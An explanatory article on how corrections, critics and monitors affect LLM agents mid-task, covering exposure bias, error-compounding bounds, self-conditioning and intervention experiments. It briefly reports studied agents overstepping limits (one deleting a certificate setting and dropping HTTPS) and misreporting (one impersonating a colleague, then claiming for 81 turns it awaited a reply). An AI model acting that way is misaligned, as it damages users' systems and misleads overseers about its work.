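# Correcting an AI Agent Partway Through a Task: When Corrections Push It Off-Distribution and Compound Its Errors

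## What happens when an agent is corrected partway through

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly prompting a language model for the next action and then performing it, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a command. A run can take hundreds of steps, and people often intervene before it ends by typing a remark, undoing an edit, or having a second model monitor the first and interrupt when something looks wrong. A *correction* is any deliberate change that the agent itself, another model or a person makes to a run before it ends. The agent then has to continue from a situation that neither its training nor its own behaviour would have produced. This sometimes helps it recover from a mistake, but sometimes leads it to abandon a sound approach and make errors it would otherwise have avoided.

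In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) gave a question-answering agent a *critic*, a small model that watches a run and predicts whether it will fail. In one run, the agent, which used the open-weight model Qwen-3-8B, was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. It had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, immediately. The critic intervened anyway, at step 0, so the agent ran a search, which set off another intervention. After 18 steps the agent had used up its allowance without submitting an answer. The critic's stock warning predicts that the action may lead to failure and ends "Please reconsider your approach", but it gives no hint of what might be wrong.

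Vasudev and colleagues chose that run for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The same set-up also rescued runs. Asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, the agent first guessed Carter. After three interventions, it had done some research and correctly answered Seals.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the *context*, which is all the text the model conditions on, including what it has just written. Ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, turns it into an agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, distinguishes the agent from the harness because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

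*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

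A run therefore leaves traces in both the context and the environment. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the system can reuse earlier computation. Even when the user changes a permission partway through, the harness appends a note about the change and leaves the old text alone. A mistake at step 3 is still in the prompt at step 40, unless the history has grown so long that the harness has replaced it with something shorter. The agent's tool calls also change real files, and those changes persist whatever happens to the text. A user can easily correct one and miss the other, since telling the agent that its edit was wrong doesn't fix the file, and restoring the file without telling the agent leaves the edit in the context.

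### Policy, trajectory and exposure bias

The standard vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning and imitation learning. A *policy* is the rule that maps the situation so far to the next action. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes it as $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ given the parameters $\theta$ that training has set. A *trajectory* is the sequence that one run produces:

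$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$$

A language-model agent's trajectory consists of observations, reasoning, actions and results. The policy is the trained model, which one can describe at the level of single tokens or whole tool calls.

A policy's *training distribution* is the range of situations it practised on, weighted by how often each came up. A situation is *off-distribution* if it is unlike the ones in training, or unlike anything the policy reaches by its own behaviour. Santana gives the example of a learner that has copied an expert's route around obstacles. The learner misjudges a turn slightly and ends up in a dead end that the expert never entered. Because the demonstrations don't show how to get out of dead ends, its next action is likely to be poor as well.

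Language models had a version of this problem before they were used as agents. Developers commonly train them by *teacher forcing*, in which the model receives the correct preceding words at every position and learns to predict the next one. When the model generates text, it predicts each word from the words it has already generated. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*. *SOAR* (2026), a paper on image-generating models with a similar mismatch, traces the idea to work by Bengio and colleagues in 2015.

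*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) defines exposure bias as an inequality between two predictions, in which the probabilities the model gives the next token after its own earlier tokens differ from those it gives after the correct ones. Almost any competent model would meet this definition, since it should predict different words after different openings. The problem is that the openings come from different sources in training and generation. In training, an opening $h$ is drawn from the data, $h \sim p_{\text{data}}$, and the model learns to predict well after openings of that sort. In generation, $h$ is drawn from the model's own output, $h \sim p_{\text{model}}$, which may contain mistakes that the data did not. This mismatch does not guarantee that errors will accumulate. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2018) treats error propagation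 as a separate concept and found that the literature had overstated its role in translation.

A correction adds text, or a state of the world, from a third source. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a study of models' written-out reasoning, calls text *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and *off-policy* if it would not have. Even a sentence that the same model wrote in a different run counts as off-policy here. So practice on its own output, which should reduce exposure bias, may not prepare a model for corrections. The model could have seen thousands of its own runs, mistakes included, without seeing one in which somebody changed something partway through.

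### What a correction can alter

Reaching in can mean quite different things, depending on which part of the run changes.

- A message changes the context. Someone adds text, and everything already there stays. In the version of this that Vasudev and colleagues tested, the agent's action goes ahead and a warning follows it.
- An edit changes the reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act or answer, and a harness can overwrite some of those steps, so that the model continues from lines it did not write. *Answer Engineering* (2026) does this to clinical reasoning about hearing loss, where the model tends to jump to a diagnosis before it has worked through the tuning-fork tests.
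- Steering changes the activations, the internal numbers that a model computes on its way to each token. As *VERS* (2026) describes it, the method adds a direction to the residual stream, the running internal state that each layer of the model reads and updates. One way to find the direction is to compare the activations that two contrasting prompts produce. The context shows no trace of the change, except through what the model goes on to write.
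- Rollback changes the environment and the history. The harness undoes the last action or actions, restores the earlier state and lets the agent try again. Files under version control can go back like this. An email that has reached its recipient cannot.
- A takeover changes who acts. A person or a stronger model performs some of the steps and then hands control back. The training method DAgger has this built in: as Santana explains, at each step the expert acts with some probability and the learner acts otherwise, and the expert's share shrinks from round to round. Whenever the learner acts again, it starts from a state that somebody else's choices produced.

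In practice these come mixed. Vasudev and colleagues, for instance, ran rollback both silently and with a visible warning.

### Three ways a correction can do harm

A correction can put the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where its policy has had little practice and its next choice is less reliable for that reason alone. Of the three problems, only this one is strictly a distribution problem. Steering is perhaps the purest case, since it can push activations to values that ordinary text would rarely produce, and *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) warns that disturbing a model's internal representations can degrade its fluency or reasoning. But unfamiliarity does not always make a run fail. When Macar and colleagues inserted off-policy sentences into a model's reasoning, the effects on its final decision were mostly small. The model often ignored the sentence or soon wrote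 over it, so the main harm was that the correction had little effect.

A correction can also lead the agent to treat a sound approach as a mistake. This doesn't require unfamiliar input, since users often tell models that they have got something wrong. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recent models on work that checks had already confirmed as correct. A message then falsely blamed the work for a later problem, and the agent had no access to the facts that would have disproved the accusation. The sensible response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence, but the best model damaged it in 12.5% of runs and the worst in 60%. In one case, an infrastructure lead blamed a certificate setting for a mismatch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed, then deleted the setting and took the service off HTTPS. The percentages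 don't carry over to runs still under way, because the accusations were about finished work, but the *Roseanne* agent's behaviour looks much the same.

An agent can reasonably give a warning some weight, but how much depends on how often the source of the warning interrupts runs that are going fine, which the agent usually has no way of knowing. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) measured this rate for models acting as a teacher watching a student reason. GPT-5.2 intervened in 98% of the cases that the student would have got right. Even if it also intervened in every case that the student would have got wrong, an intervention would be only 1.02 times as likely on a wrong run as on a right one. A student who was 50% sure of being wrong should then become only about 50.5% sure after an intervention. The *Roseanne* critic also intervened often. In that batch of 100 questions, it intervened three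 or more times on 78, while the agent working alone got 58 right, so at least 36 runs that needed no help received three or more interventions.

Finally, a correction can leave the faulty state in place. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a wrong draft solution into the context and asked models to check it and then solve the problem afresh. On a hard subset of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% correct with no draft to 17.5% with one. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.75%, and the strongest models generally lost little. Telling the affected models outright that the draft was wrong did not restore their scores on most of the benchmarks, and their new answers still resembled the bad draft in structure. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain this, because the drafts were real failed attempts by models of the same general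 sort. Similarly, an agent may be told correctly what it got wrong while the mistake stays in its history, or in the file, for the rest of the task.

Each of the three causes has a different remedy. Unfamiliarity calls for corrections closer to what the model would have written, or for training on corrected runs. An agent that gives up sound work too easily needs specific evidence it can check. Leftover faults have to be removed from the context and the environment. Studies often cannot distinguish between the three. The *Roseanne* run fits all of them. The warning was unusual at step 0, the agent acted as though its answer were wrong, and interrupted attempts may have built up in its context. *Answer Engineering* also reports runs in which the model would have reached the right endpoint, but repeated repairs displaced its diagnosis or its choice of treatment. Any of the three could be responsible.

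Vasudev and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the warning's wording by comparing visible interventions with silent ones. Qwen-3-8B answered 49.7% of questions correctly with the appended warning and 52.0% in the silent version. For a second model, GLM-4.7, the warning seemed to help, with 71.0% against 68.7%. They read this as a real difference between the models, which seems too strong, since by their own calculation the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about five points. It is also odd that Qwen-3-8B scored 52.0% in the silent condition but 57.0% with no critic, because nothing should change if the action goes ahead and no warning follows. Noise may well account for most of these gaps.

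### The question in testable form

Whatever the mechanism, someone deciding whether to correct a run needs the answer to one question: compared with leaving the run alone, does the correction raise the chance of success? In symbols, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = P(\text{success} \mid \text{run so far, correction}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{run so far, no correction})$$

and a correction helps when $\Delta$ is above zero. Estimating it takes paired runs. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a design, though not one that anybody had yet carried out, for edits to a model's internal processing. The experimenter picks the cases by looking only at the unedited runs, holds the prompt, the evidence and the scoring fixed, and then scores each case with and without the edit. If $n_{01}$ cases go from wrong to right and $n_{10}$ go from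 right to wrong, out of $N$, the change in accuracy is $(n_{01} - n_{10})/N$. Dividing the gains by the number of runs that fail unaided gives the *recovery rate*, and dividing the losses by the number that succeed unaided gives the *disruption rate*.

The second term of $\Delta$ is easy to forget because when a run succeeds after a correction, the correction seems to have saved it. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) includes a small check of this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. In four sets of eight cases, the experimenters prompted models either to reflect and choose a different action or to replan their next three steps. Eight of the 32 corrected runs succeeded, but only one did better than letting the agent carry on.

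## Why one deviation can lead to more errors, and what stops it

The simplest model of a long task assumes that mistakes have nothing to do with one another. An agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the run. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. Setting $p^t = 0.5$ and taking logarithms gives the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, its 50% horizon:

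$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This comes to about 69 steps for an agent that is right on 99% of steps, and 693 for one that is right on 99.9%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the horizon, since halving a small error rate roughly doubles it. By the same arithmetic, a monitor that ruins one more step in every thousand would cut the 99.9% agent's horizon from 693 steps to about 346.

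Real agents can do worse or better than $p^t$ predicts, because one mistake can make the next more likely, but an agent can also notice a mistake and repair it. Chen and colleagues treat the formula as a null model, a baseline for comparing results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes that comparison for ten models. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. If a task about four times as long were equivalent to four short ones in a row, the model should have solved $0.758^4$, or 33.0%, of the longer tasks. It solved 22.2%, which the paper attributes to agents persisting in an error once they have made it. But the ten models averaged 76.3% on the short tasks and 50.5% on the long ones, and $0.763^4$ is only 33.9%, so the typical model probably did better than independence predicts.

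### How one mistake can cost the rest of the run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad things can get when a mistake does affect later steps. Their learner copies an expert by *behaviour cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning: it sees the situations that the expert met and practises predicting what the expert did. Let $\epsilon$ be its average error rate in those situations, let the task have $T$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. In outline, the argument runs like this:

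1. Until its first error, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in the kind of situation it trained on. Write $\epsilon_i$ for its error rate there at step $i$. These rates average $\epsilon$, so they add up to $T\epsilon$.
2. The chance that the first error has come by step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. That sum is at most $T\epsilon$.
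3. After the first error the learner may be somewhere the expert never went. Its training error is no guide to how it behaves there, so the bound assumes the worst, a full cost of 1 at every remaining step.
4. The expected extra cost of any one step is therefore at most $T\epsilon$, and over $T$ steps it is at most $T \times T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result as

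$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\hat\pi$ the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's.

If an agent has an error rate of 0.01 at every step of a 50-step task and never recovers, the probability that it has gone off course by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$. Adding this up over the 50 steps gives about 11 expected steps off course, while the bound is 25. The bound is higher because it also has to cover errors concentrated at the start. An agent that gets the first step wrong half the time, and would otherwise copy the expert perfectly, also has an average error rate of 0.01. It is off course for all 50 steps in half its runs, which averages exactly 25. If the task were twice as long, the first agent would spend about 37 steps off course on average instead of 11, even though its error rate at each step is the same.

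Step 3 is the pessimistic one, and Ross and colleagues give a bound that doesn't need it. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows in proportion to the task's length as long as $u$ stays fixed. If the expert could always undo a slip within about five steps, $u$ would be around 5, and the 50-step task would take at most 2.5 extra steps.

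However, $\epsilon$ here is the error rate in the situations that the learner reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. Plain behaviour cloning does not control this rate, though DAgger, which the same paper introduced, is a way to reduce it. $u$ depends on the task as much as on anyone's skill. For example, if an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, even an expert can't get back on course in five steps.

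### When the growth is slower, and when it is faster

Error that grows with the square of the task's length is a worst case, though people often cite it as a fact about imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can avoid it. Their version trains with the logarithmic loss, the standard one for language models, which penalises the learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. They measure the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run, rather than a per-step error rate. The two runs are identical until the first departure, so this chance is the same whether it is measured on the expert's run or the learner's, and the argument doesn't have to add error for moving from the expert's situations to the learner's.

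With $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of policies for the learner to choose from, the shortfall against the expert is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most reward that a run can earn. The length does not appear, except that $R$ equals $T$ if every step can earn up to 1. The growth is then linear. If the whole run earns a single reward at the end, there is no growth at all.

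This result requires strong conditions. The set $\Pi$ must contain the expert's own policy, the learner must use the same parameters at every step (as transformers do), and the expert must be deterministic. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the number of demonstrations the learner needs can again grow with the square of the task's length. A mismatch between the expert and what the learner can represent may also bring back the dependence on length. Foster and colleagues' experiments, on tasks including a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, found no significant rise in the shortfall on longer tasks, but they gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, which guaranteed the first condition. Human writers are not deterministic, and nobody knows whether a given network can represent them.

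All of these bounds also assume that the agent leaves the expert's path only through its own mistakes, so a well-trained agent seldom leaves it. A person who edits the run can take the agent off the path with certainty at any step, and the low chance of the agent leaving by mistake doesn't limit the errors that follow.

Robots can fare much worse, because their actions are continuous quantities, which a learner can approximate but not match exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves, a smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert can make errors that grow exponentially with task length. The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. The policy that steadies one fails to steady the other,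 so any policy the learner picks destabilises one of them. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control produced larger errors than the learned policies at first but smaller errors than all of them by the end, because the system settled when left alone.

Executing actions in blocks of four or eight, without reacting in between, reduced the compounding of errors. This is a clear case in which reacting to a small deviation does more harm than ignoring it. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can also prevent the problem. Language-model agents differ in that they choose between discrete tokens, where errors grow polynomially at worst.

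### What a monitor does to the balance

A small example shows how a correction mechanism changes these sums. The numbers are invented for the purpose and come from no experiment. An agent is either on course or off course. At each step it leaves its course with chance 0.01 and, if it is off course, returns with chance 0.05. In the long run departures and returns balance, so the share $x$ of steps off course satisfies $0.01(1-x) = 0.05x$, which gives

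$$x = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.05} = 16.7\%$$

Over the first 50 steps, this agent spends about 6 off course, compared with 11 for the agent that never recovers. After that, it is off course for about one step in six, so the total grows linearly.

Now add a monitor. It fires on 10% of the steps on which the agent is on course, and 20% of those false alarms derail the agent, which adds 0.02 to the chance of leaving. It also catches 80% of the steps on which the agent is off course and repairs 10% of those, which adds 0.08 to the chance of returning. The share of steps off course becomes

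$$\frac{0.01 + 0.02}{(0.01 + 0.02) + (0.05 + 0.08)} = \frac{0.03}{0.16} = 18.75\%$$

So the monitor makes things slightly worse, although it fires eight times as often on bad steps as on good ones. The agent spends most of its time in good states, where the monitor can only do harm. Without the monitor, the agent is already five times as likely to return from a bad state as to leave a good one. The monitor therefore helps only if it adds more than five times as much to the chance of returning as to the chance of leaving, but it adds only four times as much. It would break even if it repaired 12.5% of the bad steps it caught, rather than 10%.

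Whether the monitor helps also depends on how reliable the agent is. If the agent leaves its course with chance 0.03 instead of 0.01, the same monitor cuts the share of steps off course from 37.5% to 27.8%. If the chance is only 0.002, the monitor raises that share from 3.8% to 14.5%. A monitor tuned on last year's model could therefore become harmful if it is kept unchanged for a more reliable model.

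### What recorded runs show

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives rough real-world equivalents of these numbers, based on step-by-step labels of agents doing software engineering and general computer use. A step counts as wrong if the agent commits to a decision that was mistaken given the evidence it had and that leads away from a solution. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

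Under the two-state formula, those rates imply that 5% to 11% of steps are wrong in the long run and that a streak of wrong steps lasts only about two steps on average. Yet only 30.5% of the runs that made a first mistake went on to solve the task. Agents may often go back to taking sensible steps while the consequences of the mistake remain, which would fit both findings.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one deviation led to more errors. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been reasonable if the question had gone to the right person.

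Evidence of a mistake is often available to the agent. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Rahman and colleagues found that recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment, not on which harness ran the agent. Software agents seldom noticed their own mistakes but often recovered anyway, because this feedback exposed errors their reasoning had missed. Computer-use agents were more likely to notice that something was wrong and then stay stuck.

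Rahman and colleagues conclude that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Errors do follow errors that much more often, but the first error may not have caused the second. Suppose that 95% of runs are easy, with errors on 1% of steps, that 5% are hard, with errors on 45%, and that errors within each run are independent. A step would then be wrong 32% of the time after a wrong step and 2.3% of the time after a right one. The ratio is 14 even though no error causes another, because a wrong step is a sign that the run is hard. Differences in difficulty could also explain why Wang and colleagues found that edits by the coding harness SWE-agent succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Testing whether one error causes another requires changing the history while keeping the task the same.

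### The dispute over exposure bias

Before language-model agents existed, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether text-generation models do worse when they continue their own text. If so, they should do much better when continuing real text. The researchers trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles, gave it openings of 20 to 60 tokens from either real articles or the model itself, and compared the next 20 tokens. Real openings improved automatic quality scores by about 1% at most, and the gap did not widen with longer openings. On a scale of 0 to 5, human raters gave the continuations 3.74 after 20-token real openings and 3.72 after the model's own. With 60-token openings, the ratings were 3.61 and 3.59.

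When He and colleagues made the openings much worse by shuffling the words, one quality measure dropped by 6% to 10%, but the effect faded as the model kept writing. They called this self-recovery. They also point out that their test has a weakness, because a model that ignored the preceding text altogether would pass it easily.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion. They showed that teacher forcing amounts to behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, so the range from $T\epsilon$ to $T^2\epsilon$ applies to language models too. Then they had GPT-2, a small model, continue Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. At each position they measured how far its predictions were from those of a reference model, a GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia. The accumulated error grew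 almost with the square of the length.

The amount of extra error depended on how the model chose tokens. Always taking the most likely token produced 61% more error than $T\epsilon$, the minimum when errors don't accumulate. Beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once, produced 70% more, and ordinary random sampling produced 39% more.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues scored short continuations and used random sampling, which accumulated the least error in the later study. The later study did find accumulation, but far less than the quadratic worst case. An excess of 70% puts the total at 1.7 times the minimum, whereas the upper bound for 512 tokens is 512 times the minimum. Neither study settles much about agents, because a Wikipedia-style paragraph can wander and still be decent, while a running total or a configuration file has to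 be right.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step has one right answer. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total, without writing out any reasoning. The model has all the facts it needs and doesn't have to plan. All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested, except the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

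Sinha and colleagues mainly measure *turn accuracy*, which is whether the total changed by the right amount since the previous turn, even if the earlier total was already wrong. An old mistake therefore doesn't count a second time. If errors were independent, turn accuracy would stay level, but it fell steadily. One possible reason is that models get worse as the context gets longer, whatever is in it. The other is that models are more likely to make a mistake when the context contains their own earlier mistakes, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Training models to predict the most likely continuation might produce this, since the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

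To separate the effect of context length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Context length was the same each time. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy at that turn fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Because the researchers set that share themselves, the result is causal evidence that earlier errors lead to later ones, which recorded runs can't provide.

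When the history contained no errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. But even these models became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be due to *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at this, and the same ability may lead them to continue a pattern of mistakes.

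Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, behaved differently. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 whether all their earlier answers were right or all were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to do the task correctly rather than to continue the text. Alternatively, the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn closer to a fresh start.

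The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which supports the second explanation. This is a little puzzling, because the new total depends on the last one unless the model adds up all the words again. Written reasoning alone was not enough, since Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step, without that kind of training, still got worse as the errors in their history increased. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped models that don't think first, but this works only where the next step needs nothing older.

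Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated agent failures on three benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was behind roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools and research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These are loose estimates, because they looked for descriptions of agents repeating or building on earlier mistakes, and an agent that simply can't do the task would look the same.

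### Tests from 2026

Later experiments agree that mistakes in the context do harm, but they suggest that more than one thing is going on.

Some of the later errors are copies of earlier ones. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models lost 10–42% of their performance after seeing one earlier mistake and 24–62% after five. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, more than 75% of the wrong answers from seven open-weight models were identical to a wrong answer already in the context. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one. Copying doesn't explain the running-sum results very well, because the correct total changes from turn to turn and an old total would rarely look plausible. In that task, models seem to pick up a general tendency to be wrong.

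A model can also carry an old error forward without making any new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model kept a counter over 200 steps. Around step 100, the experimenters changed the model's own last line so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the altered number and never returned to the true count. Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy would not count this as an error, provided that the counter kept rising by the right amount.

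In a second set of runs, the model got a reminder of the last valid count before every later message. The reminders seem to have worked in every run, since the reported p-value is what 20 successful runs against none would produce. But the experiment doesn't show that a single reminder would have been enough.

The evidence on model size is mixed. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compares two ways of giving small coding models another attempt at a problem, either showing them their failed program or letting them start afresh without it. Showing the failed program lowered scores by 6.1 percentage points. Adding a similar amount of code from solved problems did not lower them, so prompt length doesn't explain the drop. The paper attributes the harm to self-conditioning in particular, but the comparison can't quite establish that, because the added code was both correct and from other problems.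 The harm appeared in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, where reflecting on the failure worked slightly better than starting afresh. In the running-sum task, by contrast, the harm appeared in even the largest models without thinking.

The model's earlier behaviour also matters. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) holds the question fixed and varies the model's preceding behaviour. For Llama 3.1, refusing a request and flattering the user both carried over to the next answer fairly strongly, while inventing facts carried over only weakly. So a failure in the context does not necessarily make every kind of failure more likely.

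Thinking does not always protect a model, however. GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers, but the wrong drafts that Cheng and colleagues gave it still misled it. The most likely reason for the difference is that the drafts concerned the problem the model had to solve. In the running-sum task, the wrong answers belonged to earlier turns, so a thinking model could work out the new answer without dwelling on them. Most corrections to an agent are more like the drafts, since they draw attention to the faulty work and ask the agent to continue from it.

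*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out another difference between these experiments and a working agent, which is that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from altered histories in tasks with no external environment. When Sinha and colleagues inserted a wrong total, the text containing it was the task's only state. For an agent that edits files, correcting only the history can do harm, because the history then no longer matches the files.

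## Testing whether a correction helps more runs than it harms

Knowing why errors follow errors doesn't settle whether a given correction will pay off, so somebody has to measure it. Vasudev and colleagues do this by giving an agent each task twice, once alone and once with the critic free to intervene. Each task then falls into one of four groups:

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
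|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | $A$ | $C$ (recovered) |
| Succeeds alone | $B$ (disrupted) | $D$ |

If there are $N$ tasks, the agent alone fails at a rate of $p = (A+C)/N$. The recovery rate is $r = C/(A+C)$ and the disruption rate is $d = B/(B+D)$. The change in the success rate is then

$$\frac{C - B}{N} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

If a correction ruins good runs at the same rate as it rescues bad ones, it helps more runs than it harms only when the agent would fail more than half the time without the correction. If it ruins them at three times that rate, the agent has to fail more than 75% of the time. The same correction can therefore help a weak agent and hurt a strong one, much like the monitor in the two-state example.

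### A pilot on 50 household tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning a critic on. Their own pilot used Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent alone failed 89% of the time, rollback recovered about 12% of the failures, and it disrupted about 56% of the successes. The threshold is $0.56/(0.12+0.56)$, or 82%. Since 89% is above that, rollback should help, by

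$$0.893 \times 0.12 - 0.107 \times 0.56 \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

The formula necessarily matches rollback's 4.7-point gain in the pilot, because it only rearranges the pilot's own counts. The larger evaluation, on 202 tasks, is closer to a real test. The agent failed 94.2% of the time there, so the pilot's $r$ and $d$ predict a gain of about 8 points. Both versions of rollback helped, but by much less than that, gaining 1.1 and 2.1 points according to the results table (the paper's text gives 4.7 here too).

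One reason is that $d$ is estimated from very few runs. Three runs of each of the 50 tasks make 150, and the percentages are consistent with the agent succeeding alone in 16 of them, of which rollback disrupted 9. A standard 95% interval for 9 out of 16 is 33% to 77%. With $r$ held at 12%, the threshold could be from 74% to 87%. But $r$ is also uncertain. It comes from 16 recoveries in 134 failures, which gives an interval of roughly 7% to 19%. If $d$ were at the top of its interval and $r$ at the bottom, the threshold would be 91%, and under the rule the critic would be left off.

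The net change is simpler to look at. With 16 runs recovered and 9 disrupted, the 95% interval for the gain is about −2 to +11 points. This interval is too narrow, because three runs of the same task aren't independent.

### Results for three agents

The critic in the main experiment is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from recorded runs, labeling each step with the final outcome of its run. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of giving a random step from a failed run a higher failure score than a random step from a successful one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. A critic with 14 billion parameters did no better.

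The critic intervened when its predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, up to three times per run, with either a rollback or an added warning. The researchers tested both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with *calibrated* ones, rescaled to match actual failure rates more closely. The benchmarks were 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article; 30 GAIA tasks; and the 202 ALFWorld tasks. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate with raw probabilities, then with calibrated ones.

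| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Rollback | Added warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3%, 54.7% | 51.3%, 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3%, 68.7% | 67.3%, 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0%, 38.0% | 34.7%, 36.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5%, 12.2% | 8.9%, 10.0% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3%, 27.8% | 23.3%, 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3%, 16.7% | 12.2%, 14.4% |
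| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9%, 6.9% | 8.6%, 7.8% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8%, 15.0% | 15.3%, 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6%, 15.8% | 15.3%, 16.5% |

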